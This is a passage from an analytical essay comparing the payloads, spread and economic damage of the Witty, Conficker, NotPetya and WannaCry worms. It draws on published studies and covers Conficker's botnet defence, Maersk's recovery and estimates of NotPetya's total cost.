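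The defenders are right that the payload affected what the victims had to repair. The Navy's staff had to clean infected machines and restore connections, but the reports do not describe them rebuilding lost files. Slammer's victims had less to do on each machine. If either worm had erased disks, restarting and patching would not have brought the data back.

Some of the harm from traffic is nevertheless permanent. Passengers on a cancelled flight lose a day, and an emergency service can't always make up for a delay. When Slammer hit the 911 system in Washington state, the staff went back to pen and paper. Litchfield wrote that the failure could have caused "real problems for real people", and it made him reconsider publishing details of security flaws.

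## Witty and Conficker: destruction with small reach, and reach without destruction

Slammer and Welchia left their victims' files intact, so neither showed what a fast worm with a destructive payload would do. Witty, which appeared in March 2004, did corrupt its victims' disks, but it infected only about 12,000 machines. Conficker, a Windows worm released in November 2008, infected about 10 million machines and let its makers control them remotely. As far as anyone knows, the makers used them only to send spam and sell fake antivirus software.

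### What Witty did to its hosts

Witty infected computers through a flaw in firewall and intrusion-detection programs made by Internet Security Systems (ISS), so it reached only machines whose owners had installed security software. The security firm eEye found the flaw on 8 March 2004, and ISS released a corrected version the next day. eEye published a description on 18 March, and the worm began to spread on the evening of 19 March. Owners who first heard of the flaw from eEye therefore had little more than a day to install the correction.

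In *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, Shannon and Moore (2004) tracked the outbreak from a large block of unused internet addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact such addresses, so traffic to them can reveal a worm that picks its targets at random. Shannon and Moore estimated that about 12,000 machines were vulnerable and that Witty infected nearly all of them within 45 minutes. Witty took half an hour longer than Slammer to run out of targets, though Slammer infected at least six times as many machines. At the peak, Witty's hosts were sending more than 11 million packets a second.

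Between bursts of sending copies of itself, the worm overwrote small, randomly chosen parts of the host's disk until the machine crashed or somebody restarted it. Restarting stopped the damage but didn't undo it, and a machine couldn't restart if the worm had overwritten data it needed to start up.

Shannon and Moore call Witty the first widespread internet worm with a destructive payload. This is true only if we leave out email worms, because ILOVEYOU had corrupted documents in 2000.

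### Destroying a host and spreading from it

A worm that destroys its host can no longer spread from that machine. This suggests that destructive worms should infect few machines, just as a disease that kills its victims at once has little chance to infect anyone else. It would be reassuring if this trade-off were strict, because the worms that reached the most machines would then do the least damage to each.

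Witty's payload shortened the outbreak. Twelve hours after the release, half of the infected machines had stopped sending copies. Administrators had cleaned some of them or blocked their traffic, but Shannon and Moore believed the main reason was that the payload had crashed them. Slammer, which left its hosts intact, was still circulating seven years after its release.

But Witty's hosts had already spread the worm by the time they failed. It infected nearly every vulnerable machine within 45 minutes, and it took 12 hours for half of them to stop transmitting. A destructive payload reduces a worm's reach only if it disables machines before they have passed the worm on. Witty's payload mostly disabled them when there were almost no vulnerable machines left to infect, so it shortened the outbreak without making it much smaller.

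The figure of 12,000 may be too low. Mikko (2004) argued in *Witty once more*, a post on the antivirus company F-Secure's news blog, that many machines had corrupted themselves almost instantly, before outside observers could see them. Others sat behind additional firewalls that may have hidden their traffic, and there were unconfirmed reports of fairly large infections inside companies. If so, the trade-off was real for some individual machines, which crashed before they could infect others. But the worm had still reached and damaged those machines, so a higher count would mean that both its reach and its destruction were larger.

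The payload may also have stopped Witty from reaching some vulnerable machines that nobody counted. Shannon and Moore concluded that the worm had run out of targets because the number of active hosts levelled off after 45 minutes. But the number could also have levelled off because hosts were crashing as fast as the worm was infecting new ones. The slow decline over the next twelve hours makes this unlikely to be the main explanation.

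Witty's reach was small because few people used the software it attacked, and had little to do with its payload. The worm showed that fast spread could reach nearly all vulnerable machines even when they were rare. Before 2004, users of less common programs had thought themselves fairly safe from worms, since one that picks addresses at random will rarely hit a vulnerable machine.

### What the code suggests about Witty's author

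Weaver and Ellis (2004) concluded in *Reflections on Witty* that the worm's author was the first to combine skill with substantial malice. The worm was under 700 bytes long and had no significant mistakes, which suggested that the author had tested it.

The short time between eEye's announcement and the release was harder to explain. The author might have found the flaw independently, but then it would have made more sense to release the worm before ISS fixed it. An insider at ISS or eEye, or somebody reading their messages, would have had more than a week to prepare. The author could also have written most of the worm in advance and waited for a suitable flaw, or worked fast. Weaver and Ellis thought a skilled programmer could have written the worm in under two days.

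Weaver and Ellis considered the payload the best evidence of motive. An opportunist with a worm ready to release would have had more attractive uses for 12,000 machines than ruining them, such as taking control of them, so whoever ruined them presumably wanted the destruction. Weaver and Ellis suggested that the worm's author may have been attacking ISS by hurting its customers, attacking one particular customer without caring about the rest, or disabling ISS's sensors to cover a separate attack. They thought an experiment unlikely, because the author could have tested the payload privately.

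This reasoning is plausible, but it assumes that the author chose payloads as a criminal or saboteur would. Someone who wanted to show off might also have preferred a payload that people would notice. The worm is named after a placeholder in its code for a witty message, which does not seem like the work of someone with a careful plan to harm ISS, though the author could have put it there to mislead.

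Another part of the profile has held up less well. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, which they calculated was far too many for one randomly spreading copy to have produced. Weaver and Ellis inferred that the author had launched the worm from machines captured earlier, and so probably had ties to the criminal underground. A year later, in a comment on Schneier on Security's *Analysis of the Witty Worm* (2005), Weaver wrote that the worm had started from a single host and that the attacker had known some of the victims in advance, including a US military base. That knowledge would suggest the attacker was an insider.

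Errata Security (2014), a security blog, argues that chance could explain the early military infections. The US Department of Defense owned about a fifth of all internet addresses, and the blog estimates that machines running ISS software monitored the traffic to about half of those. A packet sent to any monitored address could infect the machine monitoring it, so one of the worm's first random packets would probably have hit a military system. The worm could then have spread very quickly over the department's fast connections. If this is right, the early infections are not evidence of inside knowledge or a criminal network. The payload would still be evidence that the author wanted to do damage, or at least didn't mind doing it.

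### Conficker and payloads that arrive later

Conficker exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched on 23 October 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. A second version, released at the end of December 2008, could also spread on USB sticks and by guessing weak passwords. Conficker infected military computers in Britain, France and Germany.

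Nobody knows exactly how many machines Conficker infected. Halstead and Righetti give about 10 million. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, puts the number a year after the release at between 5 and 13 million, and cites an F-Secure estimate of 15 million at the peak. The estimates vary because researchers could count only internet addresses. Many internet providers change a computer's address from time to time, so one machine can appear in the records as several. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found 223 million addresses in the records for 2009 alone.

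Once on a machine, Conficker did little except protect itself and wait. It disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, blocked access to security websites, and regularly checked a changing list of web addresses for instructions from its makers. It used so little of a computer's capacity that the owner might never notice it. Mark Bowden, a journalist who wrote a book about the worm, told PBS that Conficker "doesn't want to hurt your computer", only to use it.

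Conficker's makers could therefore choose a payload after the infection, and change it later. Shannon and Moore had warned in 2004 that botnets, which are networks of remotely controlled machines, were a more sinister threat than worms for this reason. Every worm so far had carried a single payload, they wrote, whereas botnet operators could easily give their machines new functions.

A payload that can arrive later makes it much harder for victims to know how much damage to expect. In 1988, the MIT team could call the Morris worm harmless once they understood its code. Researchers understood Conficker's code within weeks, but they could not learn from it what the makers would send next. Depending on what that was, an infected machine could have suffered almost no damage or lost everything on its disk.

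People disagreed about how much damage Conficker could have done. Phillip Porras, whose team at the research institute SRI analyzed the worm, told The New York Times that in the worst case it could become a weapon for disrupting countries and the internet itself. *A noble quest to beat back a cyber threat*, a Brookings review of Bowden's book, replies that the makers could have caused large-scale disruption, forcing major websites offline for hours or days by flooding them with traffic, but that people would have recovered. This is a reasonable view of flooding, but it is less convincing as a limit on what Conficker could do, because its makers could install other programs on the infected machines, and a program that erased files would have done more lasting damage.

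### What Conficker's makers did with it

The first version of Conficker made infected machines try to fetch a file from TrafficConverter.biz, a business that paid people to distribute fake antivirus software. KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site, reports that TrafficConverter.biz received more than 83 million requests from at least 179,000 addresses in twelve hours on 24 November 2008. The requested page appears not to have existed. Conficker's makers may have been trying to earn commissions and made a mistake, or wanted to overwhelm the site or draw the police's attention to it.

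Conficker's operators installed a payload on some of the machines in April 2009. It included Waledac, a program that sent spam and could steal data, and a fake antivirus program. Scientific American describes pop-up warnings every few minutes that correctly told owners their computers had a virus and offered to sell them a worthless remedy. According to Asghari and colleagues, the fake antivirus program cost between $50 and $100. The version of Conficker that installed it was set to remove itself on 3 May, leaving the previous version in place.

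Conficker's makers did not create Waledac, so they may have been renting out the machines they had infected to another gang. The temporary installation fits this explanation. When the Rendon Group finished its study in 2010, the makers had released no further versions and did not appear to have tried to send new instructions.

### The Conficker Working Group

The makers may have been inactive because defenders had cut them off from most of their machines. In early 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage internet names formed the Conficker Working Group. Researchers had worked out how the worm generated its daily list of 250 web addresses, so the group could register or block those addresses before the makers used them. Infected machines then contacted the defenders' servers, which recorded the contact and sent no instructions.

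In late February, the makers responded with a version that drew on a list of 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than a hundred national and general domains such as .com. It also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to help before the new list came into use on 1 April. Most agreed. Many of the people involved were volunteers who worked at night and at weekends.

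The defence also made work for people whose machines were not infected. Some addresses on the worm's lists already belonged to legitimate websites, including one owned by Southwest Airlines. Millions of infected computers were due to contact that address on 13 March, which could have slowed or disabled the airline's website. Southwest redirected the address to the working group's servers in time.

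Nothing happened on 1 April, although the press had expected a disaster. About a week later, the makers delivered their spam and fake antivirus programs through the direct connections between machines, which the group could not block. Only machines with the newer version could receive these programs. Nearly a million had been updated to it, partly because the group had failed to register a few addresses in March.

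Nearly all of the fifteen members the Rendon Group interviewed thought they had kept the makers from controlling the botnet. They were judging their own work, and core members also reviewed a draft of the study. But they openly admitted that they had failed to clean the infected machines, and one called that effort an "absolute failure". Several also doubted that they could have held off a determined opponent. The members had to block every address every day, because a single mistake could let the makers take control.

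### Too conspicuous to use

Bowden offered another explanation in The New York Times in 2019, which Bekker (2019) summarises in *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned*. According to Bowden, most experts had come to believe that Ukrainian criminals built Conficker as a platform for theft, and that it grew far larger than they had expected or wanted. Thieves prefer not to be noticed, and Conficker had become "too hot to use" because it had alarmed security experts all over the world.

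Bowden relied on a 2015 article in a restricted US government journal, which few people outside the government could check. Some public evidence supports the article's conclusion. The first version of the worm checked for a Ukrainian keyboard, and some analysts took this as a sign that its makers wanted to avoid breaking the law at home. The fake antivirus scheme shows that somebody was using the worm to make money. There is less evidence for other theories, such as that the worm was a state weapon, a test of defences or a distraction from other crimes.

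The timing complicates Bowden's account. On 12 February 2009, when the worm was already famous, Microsoft announced a $250,000 reward for information leading to the arrest of its makers. The makers released three more versions after that, and two of them added new ways to reach the infected machines. So they did not give up as soon as they attracted attention. They more likely tried to keep control, made some quick money in April and then decided the risk was no longer worth it.

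Blocked access and fear of attention probably each help explain why Conficker's makers did not do more harm. They could not easily reach the millions of machines that still had the older versions, so the fact that they left those machines alone is weak evidence of what they wanted. They did reach nearly a million machines with the newer version, and chose to install spam and fraud programs on them rather than anything more harmful. They may have feared prosecution, and they also had little to gain from destroying machines they were using to make money.

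### The arrests over fake antivirus software

In June 2011, police in Ukraine, the United States and seven other countries acted against a gang that had sold $72 million worth of fake antivirus software to about 960,000 people. The Ukrainian security service said the gang had used Conficker. The FBI told KrebsOnSecurity only that a variant of Conficker appeared to be one of the ways the gang had delivered its software.

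Asghari and colleagues attribute nearly a million purchases to the program that Conficker installed. That figure is almost certainly too high, because only about a million machines had the version of the worm that could install the program, and nearly every owner would have had to pay. Most of the gang's victims probably got the program in other ways, and Conficker's share of the $72 million is unknown.

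Police in several countries arrested people connected with the gang. The US Department of Justice's *Belarus Native Involved in Credit Card Processing ‘Scareware’ Scheme Sentenced* (2017) names two men, a Swede and a Belarusian, who each received four years in prison for processing the gang's card payments. Prosecutors charged them over the fraud and did not accuse either man of writing Conficker. The arrests support the view that criminals used the worm to make money, but they do not show who made it or why the makers stopped.

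### What the victims lost and how they recovered

Witty's victims could lose files, working time and the use of the machine. Removing the worm was easier than repairing the damage. If a disk no longer worked properly, its owner had to reinstall the system and restore the files from a backup, if there was one. Even a machine that still ran might have damaged files, and the owner could not easily tell which ones because the worm chose where to write at random. Schneier on Security's *The Witty Worm* notes that almost none of the victims were home users. Companies are more likely to keep backups, which may have limited the losses, but neither Shannon and Moore nor Weaver and Ellis estimated how much data the worm destroyed.

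Conficker left its victims' files alone. Those who fell for the fake antivirus scheme lost about $75 each, if they paid the average for all the gang's victims. Others lost the protection of their antivirus programs and security updates, and organisations had to spend time removing the worm. This was harder than restarting a computer, because the worm deleted the restore points that Windows uses to return to an earlier state, and a company that had cleaned its network could infect it again from a single USB stick.

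Many victims never removed Conficker. Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million machines still infected six years after the outbreak, long after the worm's makers had abandoned them. The number fell more slowly than people were replacing old Windows XP computers. National centres set up to help people clean their machines had no visible effect. Some internet providers may have decided that a botnet without a controller did not justify contacting their customers. But the infected machines remained open to other attackers, and some also had GameOver Zeus, which criminals used to steal from bank accounts.

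Conficker's victims could have fully restored their machines, but many had no pressing reason to. Witty's victims had to act at once, and some may have been unable to recover everything. The number of machines still infected is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a worm has done to people. Witty would look milder by that measure because its payload removed so many of its hosts from the count.

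The payload accounts for most of this difference in recoverability, but Conficker may still have cost more in total. At the prices in Weaver and Paxson's model, losing the data on all 12,000 of Witty's machines would have cost $24 million, while repairing 10 million machines would have cost $200 million. The repair estimate is too high because some owners never repaired their machines, and the data-loss estimate leaves out lost working time. A mild payload on many machines can easily cost more than a destructive one on a few. If Conficker had destroyed data of the same value on every machine, the loss would have been $20 billion.

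Witty and Conficker differed in much more than their payloads. Witty infected the machines of people who had bought security software and had barely a day's warning, while Conficker mostly infected machines whose owners had ignored a patch or could not easily install it. The worms had different authors, and only Conficker faced an organised international defence. Comparing them therefore can't show how many machines Witty would have infected with a harmless payload, or whether a destructive Conficker would have spread as far before its hosts began to fail.

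Halstead and Righetti estimate that ILOVEYOU, which corrupted documents, reached about 50 million machines, five times as many as Conficker infected. Witty and Conficker therefore don't show that wide reach and destruction usually occur separately.

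## NotPetya and WannaCry: a wiper disguised as ransomware, and real ransomware

In May and June 2017, two worms spread widely and damaged data. WannaCry, in May, encrypted its victims' files and demanded money to restore them. NotPetya, which appeared on 27 June, seemed to do the same, but its makers had no way to restore what it encrypted. Both worms used EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for five years before a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017. Because the worms shared this way in but carried different payloads, comparing them may help show how much the payload matters, though they also differed in several other ways.

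### Why paying could not restore the disk

NotPetya's makers built part of their payload from Petya, a 2016 ransomware program. Petya encrypted the index that Windows uses to locate files on a disk. The files were still on the disk, but the computer could not find them or start.

Petya's makers could reverse the encryption. The program encrypted the index with a random key and then erased the key. Before erasing it, the program made a copy that only the makers could unlock, which it displayed on the victim's screen as a long "installation ID". A victim who paid sent the ID to the makers, who unlocked it and recovered the key.

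NotPetya also displayed an installation ID, but Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* traced the ID through the code and found that it was random data. The ID contained no key, so the attackers could not have extracted one even for a victim who paid.

A reader of Kaspersky's post objected that the attackers could still have used a random ID to look up a victim's key if they kept a table matching the two. Malwarebytes' *EternalPetya and the lost Salsa20 key* (2017), a guest post by the independent researcher Hasherezade, shows why this is very unlikely. She found that NotPetya generated the ID before the key existed, stored the key on the victim's disk, used it and erased it. She confirmed the erasure by comparing copies of the disk from before and after the encryption. The attackers could have built such a table only if the infected machine had sent them the key before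 erasing it, and her account includes no such step. An alert from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also reports no evidence of a link between the key and the ID.

The day after the outbreak, the security researcher Matt Suiche found a different kind of damage. NotPetya and the 2016 Petya program both replaced the start of the disk with their own code. *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* (Suiche, 2017) showed that the 2016 program first saved the original contents so that it could restore them, while NotPetya saved only the first block and overwrote the next 18 without reading them. Suiche conceded that most computers leave those blocks empty, so the overwriting rarely destroyed data. The change mattered more as evidence of intent, since somebody had turned a program that could undo its changes into one that couldn't. He also found that NotPetya wiped the start of the disk outright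 under certain conditions, such as when it detected one particular antivirus program.

Part of the damage was reversible in principle. NotPetya encrypted many of the victim's files while Windows was still running, and encrypted the disk's index only after a restart. F-Secure's *NotPetya is Full of Bugs and Questions* reports that the file encryption could be undone with the right key from the malware's author. But victims had also lost the index, and they soon couldn't contact the attackers, because an email company blocked the only address the attackers had given.

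Specialists later found another way to recover files, by exploiting mistakes the attackers had made in the encryption. CrowdStrike's *Full Decryption of Systems Encrypted by Petya/NotPetya* describes the security firm's method. Its analysts put 1,000 files on a test machine, let NotPetya encrypt the disk and recovered 99.5% of the files. They then tried the method on a few disks from real victims and recovered almost all the files on every disk but one, though they had no originals to check the results against. The work was slow and often needed an analyst's attention. NotPetya was still a wiper in the sense that its makers had provided no way to recover the files, but some victims whose disks seemed lost could have recovered most of their files if they had kept the disks.

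### Bad ransomware or a deliberate wiper

An attacker who can't return the data may never have meant to, or may have written bad ransomware. Several experienced researchers thought bad ransomware was at least as likely. Errata Security's *NonPetya* (2017) argued that simple mistakes best explained the blocked email address and the damaged disks.

Grooten (2017), in *48 hours after initial reports, many mysteries remain around the latest ransomware/wiper*, warned of confirmation bias. When the Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA's tools, several researchers mistakenly reported that the tools worked on fully updated Windows computers. They had expected this result, so they failed to notice that their test machines were missing a recent patch. Grooten thought people might be making a similar error about NotPetya, because so many already had an idea of who would want to harm Ukraine.

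F-Secure's analysts found many mistakes in NotPetya. It could infect the same machine again and encrypt its files twice, and parts of the code looked like placeholders for unfinished features. One of the firm's advisers called it "almost fully functional ransomware". The analysts suggested that its makers had rushed because WannaCry was prompting people to install the patch that would have kept NotPetya out.

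Suiche found that the attackers seem to have altered a finished copy of Petya by hand, without rebuilding it from its source code, which also fits the theory of a mistake. If so, they would have had to write the part that produced the ID themselves, and they might have botched it or left it for later.

The best answers to these doubts came from evidence outside NotPetya's code. ESET's *TeleBots back supply chain attacks against Ukraine* (2017) placed NotPetya in a series of attacks by a group the security firm calls TeleBots. In December 2016, the group attacked Ukrainian financial institutions with a program that overwrote files. According to SC Media, a second wave that month added a demand for 222 bitcoins, then about $250,000, which ESET did not think was serious. So the group had already disguised destruction as extortion six months before NotPetya. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots cunning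 backdoor* (2017) concluded that NotPetya's creators wanted to cause damage and had done all they could to make decryption very unlikely.

The choice of victims also suggested that this was not ordinary crime. IBM (2017) found that in every case it was handling, the first infected machine was in Ukraine, and argued that criminals who wanted money would be unlikely to restrict a worm to one country. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since criminals might have started in Ukraine because they had found an easy way in there.

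Opinion moved towards the view that NotPetya was a deliberate wiper. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection*, based on an investigation at the Ukrainian software firm where the outbreak began, concluded with confidence that the attack was meant to destroy. The F-Secure adviser who had called NotPetya ransomware later said he was no longer "allergic" to the idea that a state was behind it. The code shows that the attackers could not have restored victims' data after payment, and TeleBots' record makes it likely that they never planned to.

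### The Russian attackers and their Ukrainian target

Identifying the people behind TeleBots took longer. Nearly two weeks after the attack, Hackett (2017) wrote in Fortune's *Data Sheet* that security experts still did not agree on whether Russia was responsible. ESET tied the group to earlier attacks on Ukraine's power grid but declined to name a state.

In February 2018, the British and American governments publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks. An indictment does not prove guilt, and governments rarely publish all their evidence in such cases, but the charges fit what private analysts had already worked out about the group's methods and targets.

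The attackers released NotPetya through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program for filing taxes. They broke into the company that makes it and sent the worm to its customers disguised as an update. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), puts the number of businesses using M.E.Doc at about a million, or 80% of those in Ukraine. Once inside a company, NotPetya spread through its internal network. It used EternalBlue to enter unpatched machines, and passwords collected from infected machines to enter patched ones. Unlike WannaCry, it did not use EternalBlue to spread across the internet between organisations.

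Halstead and Righetti, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), take this as a sign that the attackers wanted to limit the damage to Ukraine. If so, they failed, because many companies with a Ukrainian office ran a single global network. The worm reached the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and a European subsidiary of FedEx. It even infected two Russian state companies, Rosneft and Gazprom.

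It is unclear whether the attackers minded the damage outside Ukraine. ESET's *New TeleBots backdoor linking Industroyer NotPetya* (2018) calls the large corporate victims abroad "most probably" unintended collateral damage. Steinberg and colleagues think Russia also wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. Both could be true, since Russia could have warned foreign firms without shutting down ports in New Jersey, and it had no reason to want Gazprom infected.

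The attackers limited where NotPetya would start and how it would spread, but not what it did to a machine. None of these analysts found a check that spared computers outside Ukraine, so the worm did the same damage to an infected computer in Copenhagen as to one in Kyiv. A payload that acted only on Ukrainian machines would have been a better safeguard, because that limit would still have applied after the worm spread beyond Ukraine.

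### How Maersk recovered

Maersk was then the world's largest container shipping company, with nearly a fifth of global capacity. Its infection began with one computer in Odessa that had M.E.Doc installed. According to Steinberg and colleagues, Maersk's IT staff had planned and budgeted to divide the company's network into separate parts, but nobody did the work because it did not count towards IT executives' pay. Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports that NotPetya crippled the network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour.

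Staff then disconnected the whole network, which took about two hours according to Steinberg and colleagues. Adam Banks, a former head of security at Maersk, recalled that it took six to eight hours, in a talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025). Either would have been too slow to save most machines. When a team checked the 3,492 computers at the Copenhagen headquarters, only eight worked.

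Seventeen of Maersk's 76 port terminals stopped. Cranes could not load or unload ships, trucks queued at the gates, and staff had to find temporary power for refrigerated containers before the food in them spoiled. Maersk also lost its main source of income, the system customers used to book shipments. After several days, employees began taking orders over WhatsApp and personal email accounts and keeping records on paper.

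Maersk set up a recovery centre in England, where up to 600 of its own staff and consultants from Deloitte worked at a time. They found backups of almost all the individual servers, between three and seven days old, according to Andy Greenberg's reporting in Wired, quoted in TimeMachineGo's *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018). At worst, Maersk could lose about a week of the records on those servers. Banks added that the company's mainframes, Linux machines and storage systems had escaped because NotPetya attacked only Windows. But the catalogue of the backups was on an infected server, so staff had to work out what was stored where.

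Maersk's recovery team could not find a backup of the company's domain controllers, about 150 servers that held a map of the network and the rules on who could use which system. Without the controllers, the team could not easily bring the restored servers back into use. The controllers copied their data to one another so that any of them could replace one that failed. This protected Maersk against losing a few controllers, but NotPetya disabled every one connected to the network.

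One copy survived because a power cut had taken a controller offline when NotPetya struck. In Greenberg's account, the controller was in Ghana. The office's internet connection was so slow that sending several hundred gigabytes to England would have taken days, and none of the staff had a British visa. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) quotes Greenberg as saying that one employee instead flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague at the airport, who carried it to London. In 2025, Banks said that the power cut was in Lagos and lasted 48 hours, and that the company jet collected the drive and the local administrator. Greenberg and Banks disagree on these details, but they agree that Maersk had one intact copy and had done nothing to ensure that it would survive.

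Once the team had the drive, it restored the ports first and the booking system soon afterwards. The terminals took more than a week to get back to anything like normal, and employees waited nearly two weeks for their computers. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Full recovery took nearly two months according to Steinberg and colleagues, and three months according to Banks.

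Banks thought the surviving drive shortened the recovery by as much as four weeks, which implies that Maersk could have rebuilt the directory by hand. Retellings often go further and suggest that the drive saved the company. Another month of disruption could still have ruined some of Maersk's customers, and a company without Maersk's money might not have lasted that long. Banks could draw on 2,000 technical staff of his own and, by his account, 10,000 more people from Deloitte and IBM.

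Banks could also have decrypted the infected machines. Microsoft broke the encryption, but only one device at a time, and he judged that rebuilding would be eight to ten days faster. The flaw in NotPetya's encryption was little help to a company with tens of thousands of encrypted computers. A small business with one encrypted computer and no backup might have chosen to decrypt it.

Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million, though some of its staff suspected that this was too low. The attack and recovery cost $700 million, not counting lost revenue, according to Banks. These totals work out to about $5,000 to $14,000 for each of the 49,000 machines Maersk reinstalled. Weaver and Paxson had assumed $1,040 per machine for their worst-case worm. Much of the difference probably comes from what a company loses when all its machines fail together. Neither total includes the losses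 of truckers stuck outside the terminals, which the head of an American trucking association put in the tens of millions of dollars.

The British advertising company WPP was hit by the same payload but reported losses of only about $15 million. Its systems were not fully connected to one another.

### What NotPetya cost

The usual figure for NotPetya's total damage, $10 billion, comes from Tom Bossert, then the White House's homeland security adviser, and no public calculation supports it. Halstead and Righetti found only one academic estimate with a published method. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a Federal Reserve working paper that appeared in the Journal of Financial Economics in 2023, estimates that the companies NotPetya infected lost $1.8 billion and their customers lost another $7.3 billion.

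To estimate the direct losses, they searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for public companies that NotPetya had infected. They found eight with usable data and added up the losses each had reported. Merck lost $670 million, FedEx $400 million and Maersk $300 million, and the other five lost between $15 million and $180 million each. These totals include repair costs and lost or postponed sales. Mondelez, a food company, spent $84 million of its $180 million total on investigating the attack and restoring its networks.

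To find the indirect losses, they used a database of trading relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies. They then compared each of these firms with others of similar size in the same country and industry that had no such link. For example, they would compare a manufacturer that shipped its goods with Maersk to a similar one that used another shipping line. The quantity they estimated was

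effect = change in (profit ÷ assets) at linked firms − change in (profit ÷ assets) at similar unlinked firms

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a weak economy. The method works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the attack, and they did move in parallel in the years before it.

Customers' profits as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group, about a quarter of the typical firm's ratio. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 2.5 points. Suppliers suffered no clear loss. Only customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected industry had measurable losses. Customers covered the shortfall by spending cash and borrowing from banks, and they did not cut jobs or investment. But they were more likely to drop the infected company as a supplier in 2018, so some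 of the eight companies lost business long after their computers were working again.

The study is good evidence that customers lost money, but its estimate of $7.3 billion is unreliable. Going by the averages in the paper, the affected customers had combined assets of about $9 trillion, so a loss of 1.3% of assets would come to nearly $120 billion a year. Crosignani and colleagues call their $7.3 billion conservative, but they seem to have reached it by taking 1.3% off the customers' profits instead of their assets. The $120 billion figure is not believable either, because their comparison gives small and large firms equal weight. The largest quarter of the customers owned about four-fifths of the assets and may have suffered much less in proportion.

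Halstead and Righetti point out other biases in both directions. The total may be too high because rivals may have made some of the lost sales. The customers' losses may be overstated a second time, because some of those rivals may be in the comparison group, and their gains would exaggerate the gap between the two groups. Some sales were only delayed. Beiersdorf, a German maker of skin-care products, reported that €35 million of sales had moved from one quarter to the next.

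The total may be too low because it omits every company in Ukraine and Russia, as well as private firms, hospitals and government agencies. Halstead and Righetti make a rough allowance for Ukraine and arrive at $17 billion, but settle on a figure of the order of $10 billion.

Halstead and Righetti's second estimate starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's statement that NotPetya had cost the country 0.5% of its national income, or about $560 million. Dividing this by 500,000 Ukrainian infections gives about $1,100 for each. They then assume that the cost of an infection is proportional to a country's income per person, so one in Germany costs 17 times as much as one in Ukraine. Adding up the costs for all the affected countries gives $2.6 billion.

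They trust this estimate less, because nobody can check the minister's claim. In the same article, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary". The result is also hard to reconcile with the companies' own reports, because it leaves about $2 billion for the world outside Ukraine, and Crosignani's eight companies alone reported $1.8 billion. Everyone else, including the French building-materials company Saint-Gobain and the law firm DLA Piper, would account for only about $200 million. Unless the companies greatly overstated their losses, or their rivals gained most of what they lost, $2.6 billion is too low.

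Any total in dollars also understates the harm to Ukrainians. A Ukrainian official said about a tenth of the country's computers failed that day and half of those were beyond repair. Incomes in Ukraine were between a tenth and a twentieth of those in the other affected countries, so the same hardship there adds much less to the total.

### What WannaCry did and what it cost

WannaCry encrypted data files and some backups but left Windows running. Its makers held a key that could reverse the encryption, so it was real ransomware, unlike NotPetya. But paying did little to help victims, because the makers could not tell which computer a payment was for. Very few victims paid. Researchers found ways to decrypt the files without the key in some cases. WannaCry stopped encrypting most newly infected machines after about seven hours, when a researcher registered a web address that the worm checked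 before acting.

Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's total damage, so they made two. For the first, they divided NotPetya's damage by its infections to get about $17,000 per machine, then multiplied this by WannaCry's 230,000 infections to get about $4 billion. They present this as an upper limit because they think WannaCry's milder payload must have done less damage per infection.

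The other estimate starts from a study by Ghafur and colleagues, which put the cost to hospitals and specialist clinics in England's National Health Service (NHS) at about £6 million. Halstead and Righetti added a guess for general practitioners and dentists, scaled the total up to the world and got about $1 billion, though they say they have little confidence in the result. Britain's health department had put the cost to the NHS at £92 million, about 15 times the hospital figure. The global estimate depends as much on the method of scaling up as on the choice of British figure. If WannaCry had cost the world economy the same share of its income as it cost the NHS of its budget, the two British figures would imply a global loss of between $4.4 billion and $68 billion.

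Steinberg and colleagues also give $4 billion for WannaCry, but this doesn't confirm the upper limit. Halstead and Righetti traced a widely circulated $4 billion figure to Cyence, a cyber insurance company that is also the source of an $8 billion figure, and could not find a calculation for either.

### Comparing the two attacks

| Estimate | Machines infected | Total damage | Damage per machine |
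|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, from company losses | about 670,000 | about $10 billion | about $17,000 |
| NotPetya, from Ukrainian figures | about 670,000 | $2.6 billion | about $3,900 |
| WannaCry, upper limit | about 230,000 | $4 billion | about $17,000, by assumption |
| WannaCry, from hospital costs | about 230,000 | $1 billion | about $4,300 |

The $17,000 is slightly more than $10 billion divided by 670,000, because Halstead and Righetti adjusted the academic estimate for inflation before dividing.

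NotPetya appears to have infected about three times as many machines as WannaCry and done between two and ten times as much damage. Halstead and Righetti calculated the upper limit for WannaCry's damage by assuming that the two worms cost the same per machine, so it can't show whether the payload accounts for the damage that the number of machines doesn't explain. Only the hospital-based estimate is independent of NotPetya. Comparing it with the company losses makes a NotPetya infection about four times as expensive as a WannaCry infection, but comparing it with the Ukrainian figures makes a NotPetya infection slightly cheaper. The Ukrainian estimate is probably too low, but the hospital estimate could be wrong by just as much.

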